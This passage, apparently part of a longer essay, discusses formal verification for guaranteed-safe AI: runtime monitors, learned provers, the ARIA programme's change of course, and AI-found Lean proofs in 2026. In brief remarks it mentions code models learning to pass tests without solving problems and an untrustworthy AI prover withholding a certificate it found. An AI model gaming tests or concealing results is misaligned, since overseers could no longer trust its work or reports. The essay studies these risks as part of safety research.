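The absence of an alarm is even harder to interpret, because the monitor is guaranteed to detect only violations that persist. If the average score is at least 0.1 at every step and the monitor bets all its money at the ideal rate, it raises an alarm within about 4,800 observations with 95% probability. For an average score of 0.01, the number is about 480,000. The table shows results for the version of the monitor that gives more weight to observations from nearby states.

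| System and disturbance | Share of observations with a violation | Alarms in 50 runs | Median delay in observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 25% | 50 | 3,043 |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 38% | 50 | 732 |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 | No median |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 11% | 34 | 28,507 |
| Linear controller, 5% weaker | 100% | 16 | No median |
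| Linear controller, 20% weaker | 100% | 50 | 2,264 |

Giacobbe and colleagues also monitored 16 neural controllers with certificates trained by the method of Badings and colleagues. When the same version tested whether V never rises on average, it raised an alarm in 43% of the runs under altered conditions. Since a system can reach an unsafe state in far fewer than 3,000 steps, such a monitor can't replace a proof obtained in advance.

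### New systems and short deployments

One argument for guaranteed safe AI is that each new AI system could be much cheaper to verify once people have written good specifications and built scalable verification methods. Evaluations, by contrast, have to start again with every new system, which tempts developers to cut corners.

A specification, a world model, a trusted checker and a filter based on safe actions can all be reused for many systems. But a proof about a particular neural policy doesn't apply to its successor, and this proof is often the part of verification that takes the most computation. A more capable system may also take actions that the old world model doesn't include, such as writing software or hiring contractors, and the modeller then has to extend the model before anyone can reuse the rest. Savings are therefore most plausible for successive systems that do the same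 job with the same set of actions.

The proposal to verify an AI system for a limited period and then verify it again divides one long check into many short ones. The main advantage is that each check can start from the system's actual state. In the earlier example of the rotating box, the bounds grow 1,024 times wider over twenty steps. If the operator measures the state after ten steps, the bounds grow only 32 times wider in each ten-step period. But if the computation needed for a check is proportional to the horizon and knowing the state doesn't reduce it, 365 daily checks take as much computation as one check for the whole year.

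The risk also adds up. If each daily check proves a failure probability of at most 10^−6, the bound for a year is 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^365, or about 3.65 × 10^−4. To keep the yearly risk at 10^−6, each check has to prove a daily risk of at most about 2.7 × 10^−9. Checks based on sampling can also give wrong verdicts. At 95% confidence, up to 18 of a year's 365 verdicts could be wrong on average.

A series of safe days can also lead to a state with no safe way out. A repair policy might postpone all maintenance that doesn't affect the next 24 hours and pass every daily check for a month. When a check fails, many machines are close to breaking down, and the safe mode has to handle them all at once. So each check must also bound the probability that the period ends in a state from which the safe mode doesn't work. The safe mode can't always just switch the system off, since a self-driving car, for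 example, needs a working controller until it has stopped.

### Learned predictors and learned provers

A developer could also train a neural network on past verification results to predict whether a new policy would pass. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate policies are safe, and the predictor accepts all 10 but also 1% of the others. About half of the roughly 20 policies it accepts are unsafe, so acceptance doesn't prove that a policy is safe. If developers train policies to be accepted, the training may also find more and more of the predictor's mistakes.

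The predictor can still save work if the verifier checks every policy the predictor accepts. At 100 processor-hours per fresh check, verifying the 20 accepted policies takes 2,000 processor-hours instead of 100,000, and every policy that passes has a proof. The predictor may wrongly reject a good policy, but its errors cannot make the verifier accept an unsafe one.

A learned prover produces a certificate or a formal proof, which a trusted checker then tests. The prover is trained once, so the break-even rule applies, with an adjustment for failed attempts. Suppose training takes 10,000 processor-hours, each attempt including the check takes 1, and the prover fails on 30% of the problems, which then need a fresh check at 100 processor-hours. The average is 1 + 0.3 × 100 = 31 processor-hours per problem, so the prover saves more time than its training took after 145 problems, compared with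 102 if it never failed.

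## Automated proof search and the dispute over feasibility

The case for verification at the scale of advanced AI depends on using the most capable available AI system to search for certificates, while a trusted checker prevents its errors from producing false guarantees. That system could try far more abstractions, ways of splitting the model and forms of certificate than engineers have time for.

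A good idea can also replace a lot of computation. For the dust filter, two short formulas gave the exact answer that even a fine grid only approximated. People find such shortcuts for small systems, and the hope is that AI will find them for systems with thousands of interacting parts.

In Dalrymple's 2024 plan for the ARIA programme, AI helps experts write the world model and the safety requirement, searches for proofs, and trains the policy to be easy to verify. When a proof fails, the checking software returns a counterexample or an error message, which the AI uses in its next attempt.

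### Whether large models can be checked even in principle

In an online discussion of Dalrymple's plan, one critic doubted that anyone could model-check a large world model even in principle. The critic argued that COOL-MC, which queries a neural policy state by state, would have far too many states and actions to go through. Verification would therefore need a coarser model, presumably a learned one. It would then either stop when the computing budget ran out, leaving some situations unchecked, or depend on the coarse model being good enough. To the critic, both options seemed to leave the guarantee incomplete.

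Dalrymple agreed that verifiers need coarse models, that AI will have to learn most of them, and that tighter bounds take more computing time. But he maintained that a program can compute, in finite time, a bound that provably holds for the original model, even if that model has a continuous state space. He pointed to interval MDPs as a way to do this. If the bound is too loose, the developers don't deploy the policy, and the project fails without causing harm.

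He is right about soundness, since with partial exploration and interval MDPs, anything the verifier leaves out makes the bound looser, not wrong. But this is a weak answer to the critic, because the bound must also be tight enough to compare with the threshold. For the dust filter, bringing the lower and upper bounds within one in ten thousand of each other takes about 10,000 cells and 75 million transitions, even though the model has only one variable and a two-day horizon.

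Dalrymple didn't expect existing methods to scale well either. He wanted powerful AI to search for certificates that combine several kinds of argument instead of relying on one coarse model of everything. For the machine site, such a certificate might add up the daily risks of a power surge, use a supermartingale for the repair backlog, and use a grid only for the dust filters. To combine these arguments, the verifier needs a world model built from components with precise connections between them. Dalrymple called the framework for building such models the hard part and the first thing to work on.

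A framework of this kind would record which components affect one another, and so where the prover can split the model, but it can't make those components independent. If forty machines share two repair crews, the prover still has to account for that dependence.

### Robot factories, computers and missing prototypes

Other critics doubted that the plan could cover anything useful at an acceptable cost. One, who had discussed it with Dalrymple in person, found it implausible that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory this way. The critic considered such a factory close to the minimum the plan would have to deliver, and also asked whether the plan would cover household robots or software that people run on their own computers.

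A factory is hard to verify because it has so many variables. A hall with forty six-jointed robot arms has 480 continuous variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, not counting the parts on the conveyor belt. A grid with 100 cells along each axis would have 10^960 cells. The developer could make the proof much easier by changing the factory, for example by putting each arm behind a barrier so that the arms can be checked separately. But the factory would then need more floor space and the arms couldn't work on the same part together, so verification would reduce the factory's output as well as take computing time.

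Computers inside the modelled world create a similar problem. An AI system might send a command that exploits an unknown flaw in a program, and critics asked whether the world model would have to contain every such flaw. A cautious model could instead treat any unfamiliar command as a possible break-in. Such a model takes little work to check, but using it would block many harmless actions. Another option is to verify the computers themselves, and critics asked whether verified computers would be nearly as cheap as ordinary ones.

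A more general objection to formal verification in AI safety concerns physical simulation. According to this objection, proving that a new virus is harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating a whole body for a year would take roughly 10^18 times as much computation, even without counting the interactions between cells.

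The reply is that a sound answer to a narrower question doesn't require such a simulation. For example, a DNA synthesiser could refuse every sequence it can't prove is outside a list of dangerous families. This check could be fast, but the machine would also refuse harmless sequences, and how many depends on how crude the list is.

The same objection implies further work after the proof is complete. A proof about a synthesiser's design doesn't show that the actual machine was built to that design, so someone has to inspect the hardware, probably more than once. Ammann's 2026 thesis for the programme treats this as an open problem, since a regulator needs good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system in question.

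Supporters pointed to progress in neural network verification, which they said had gone from networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022. But network size is a poor guide to difficulty, and they acknowledged that model checking of trained policies was limited to simple environments. After two years, one of them complained that nobody had published even a toy version of the plan, such as a simple video game with a formal world model and a verified player. A toy version should have existed by then unless it was hard to build, in which case people needed to know.

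The critic of the robot factory also wanted small prototypes to test the most doubtful steps, and expected the prototypes to fail. Experiments such as those of Badings and colleagues test one such step by training policies together with certificates, but their systems have two to four variables and follow handwritten equations.

### ARIA's change of course

The 2024 plan was meant to produce a much larger demonstration. Dalrymple wanted a learned controller for an important system, such as an electricity grid, that had proven probability bounds and outperformed uncertified controllers, at first in simulation. Ideally, each application would offer a family of problems, ranging from almost trivial to larger than anyone could handle in practice. The results would have shown at what size verification stops working.

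He also planned for the possibility that proof search would fall short:

- Exact reasoning about the world model might be intractable. Neural networks would then approximate it, or guide algorithms for NP-complete problems that are practical only with good guesses.
- If the AI couldn't find a proof, the developer could submit the record of a randomised estimate. The random numbers would have to match a public source, so that an auditor could confirm that nobody had picked favourable ones.
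- If checking every case in advance took exponential computation, a fast verifier could check each decision during operation. A backup policy with stronger guarantees would take over when a check failed.

These alternatives are easier to achieve because they guarantee less. The revised plan explicitly extended the research from sound bounds to estimates that are guaranteed to be correct only in the limit of infinite computing time. On the 0 to 10 scale, such estimates rank below the level at which strong guarantees begin.

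In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the selection of a team for the machine-learning part of the programme. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought many of the necessary skills would soon arrive without a dedicated team, and that he would more likely than not have rejected all the applicants. The £18 million set aside for this work went to the software tools instead.

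Dalrymple wanted AI companies to use these tools in training too. A model that learns to write code by passing tests can learn to satisfy the tests without solving the problem. This is much harder when the model must produce a proof that covers every case and passes a trusted checker.

His leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Ammann's thesis of May 2026 likewise starts with cybersecurity and leaves more complex physical systems until the tools have matured. It cites a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA in which verified software, including the operating-system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a manned helicopter. The effort needed for such proofs has grown steeply with the size of the system, but Ammann expects AI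 to change this.

Ammann is more cautious about neural networks that control physical systems. Ammann writes that a closed-form proof that a network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable", and calls neural certificates a promising alternative. However, the exponential growth in the number of cells to check would still be a problem, because a national power grid has far more variables than the four in the largest system that Badings and colleagues tested. Ammann also calls for infrastructure that checks proofs in parallel and, after a change, rechecks only the parts affected. This would save a lot of time, but the number of cells would still grow exponentially.

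ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the falling chance of a timely international agreement on the original plan. Neither the interview nor the new thesis cites a failure of model checking. Still, the change postponed the most direct test of davidad's feasibility hypothesis. A verified firewall would show that AI makes proofs easier to produce, but not that anyone can compute tight bounds for a large stochastic model, because a firewall follows exact rules and its main requirements involve no probabilities.

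### What AI provers achieved in 2026

The most striking evidence on proof search is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he worked on it for about six weeks with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs.

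Lean's trusted part is a small program called the kernel, which checks every logical step. Lean has had bugs, but as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. One day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

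They took precautions that would also suit an untrusted AI prover. The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof that contained no executable code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere with them. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

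Checking the proof took far less time than searching for it. The exported proof is 61.6 gigabytes. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the fastest checker accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, using about 50 gigabytes of memory. An independent checker took just under 28 minutes on 80 threads. Older versions of two checkers didn't support one of the constructions in the proof and correctly gave no verdict.

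International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that nobody yet fully understands the proof. At level 9 of their scale, Dalrymple and colleagues accept proofs that nobody fully understands.

A world-model certificate the size of the Riemann proof, 61.6 gigabytes, could store one eight-byte number per state for a site of sixteen machines. The fastest checker would take about a billion years to read a certificate in the same format for the forty-machine site. The Riemann proof can cover infinitely many cases because it uses general arguments instead of going through the cases one by one. A certificate for a large world model would also have to use general arguments.

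Formal proofs are also much longer than the same arguments in ordinary writing. A post on the blog *Computational Complexity* suggests that the ratio between the two lengths, called the "de Bruijn factor", is probably very large in theoretical computer science, and gives this as a reason why Lean contains few of the field's theorems (Computational Complexity, 2026). AI can now do much of this extra work. In November 2026 the company Axiom released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which turns a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry into about 16 million lines of Lean, or roughly 2,100 lines per page. Later proofs can import its theorems without repeating the work.

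Lean has checked every proof in this library, but people have not yet reviewed the part that AI agents wrote. Axiom keeps that part separate until someone has compared it with the original text. A mistaken definition can lead to a valid proof of the wrong theorem. An AI system that translates a world model into Lean could make the same kind of mistake.

Much of the evidence on software comes from companies that sell verification, so it is less independent. Logical Intelligence (2026) reports that its AI agent solved 94% of the problems in VeriSoftBench, a test based on real software, and all of the problems in Verina, another verification test. In Metz's *Cyber Defence*, the Stanford professor Clark Barrett, who co-founded a verification company, argues that the methods used to prove open conjectures can also verify software. Experts need years to verify a program by hand, and companies hope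 to reduce this to hours or days. But Metz reports that AI is significantly harder to train for software verification than for mathematics, and that someone must first specify what the program should do.

Proofs about software also need maintenance. Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, describes a program that he had proved correct seven years earlier. The code hadn't changed, but the latest version of the proving tool could no longer complete the proof because it searched differently. Repairing the proof would have taken him several days, so he gave the task to an AI agent. This problem arises when developers store only hints and repeat the search each time. Storing a complete certificate avoids it, because a fixed checker will still accept the certificate years later.

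### What a better prover can change

These results make it much more plausible that AI can find a certificate when a reasonably short one exists. The earlier certificate, which adds up the machines' daily failure rates, uses the same argument for four thousand machines as for forty. A capable prover would find that argument immediately, and might find far less obvious ones for systems that engineers see no way to verify.

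AI can also help when the system is unsafe by searching for a scheduler that breaks the requirement. If the scheduler follows a simple rule on a small enough part of the model, the checker can confirm the violation. Developers then know they have to change the policy rather than look for a better proof.

Faster search doesn't shorten a certificate that has to be long. Some certificates are long only because the prover missed a simpler argument, which may still be found. But complexity theory suggests that some succinct models have no short certificate that is quick to check. If the prover has to go through the states one by one, making it a million times faster lets it handle only ten more machines at the site in the same time.

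When a search fails, the developer can't tell whether no short certificate exists, the prover missed one, or an untrustworthy AI system found one and withheld it, which the checker could not detect. Ammann accepts that the benefit from AI depends partly on how reliable and well aligned it is, even in a workflow that doesn't trust it blindly.

A better prover also cannot tighten a bound that the abstraction has made loose. The dust filter's upper bound of 32.25% with ten equal cells is the exact worst case of the interval MDP, so no proof based on that model alone can show that the probability is below 30%. A tighter proof has to use the original filter, with either better cells or a formula.

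For the machine site, the equivalent would be a better description of how the machines compete for repair crews. Experiments could test whether AI can find one that is both compact and precise enough. A researcher could run the same prover on sites with ten, twenty and forty dissimilar machines and two shared crews, and record the length of each certificate and the gap between its bound and the best available estimate. Direct evidence for feasibility would be both staying small as the number of machines grew. The 2026 proofs in mathematics and software don't measure either quantity.
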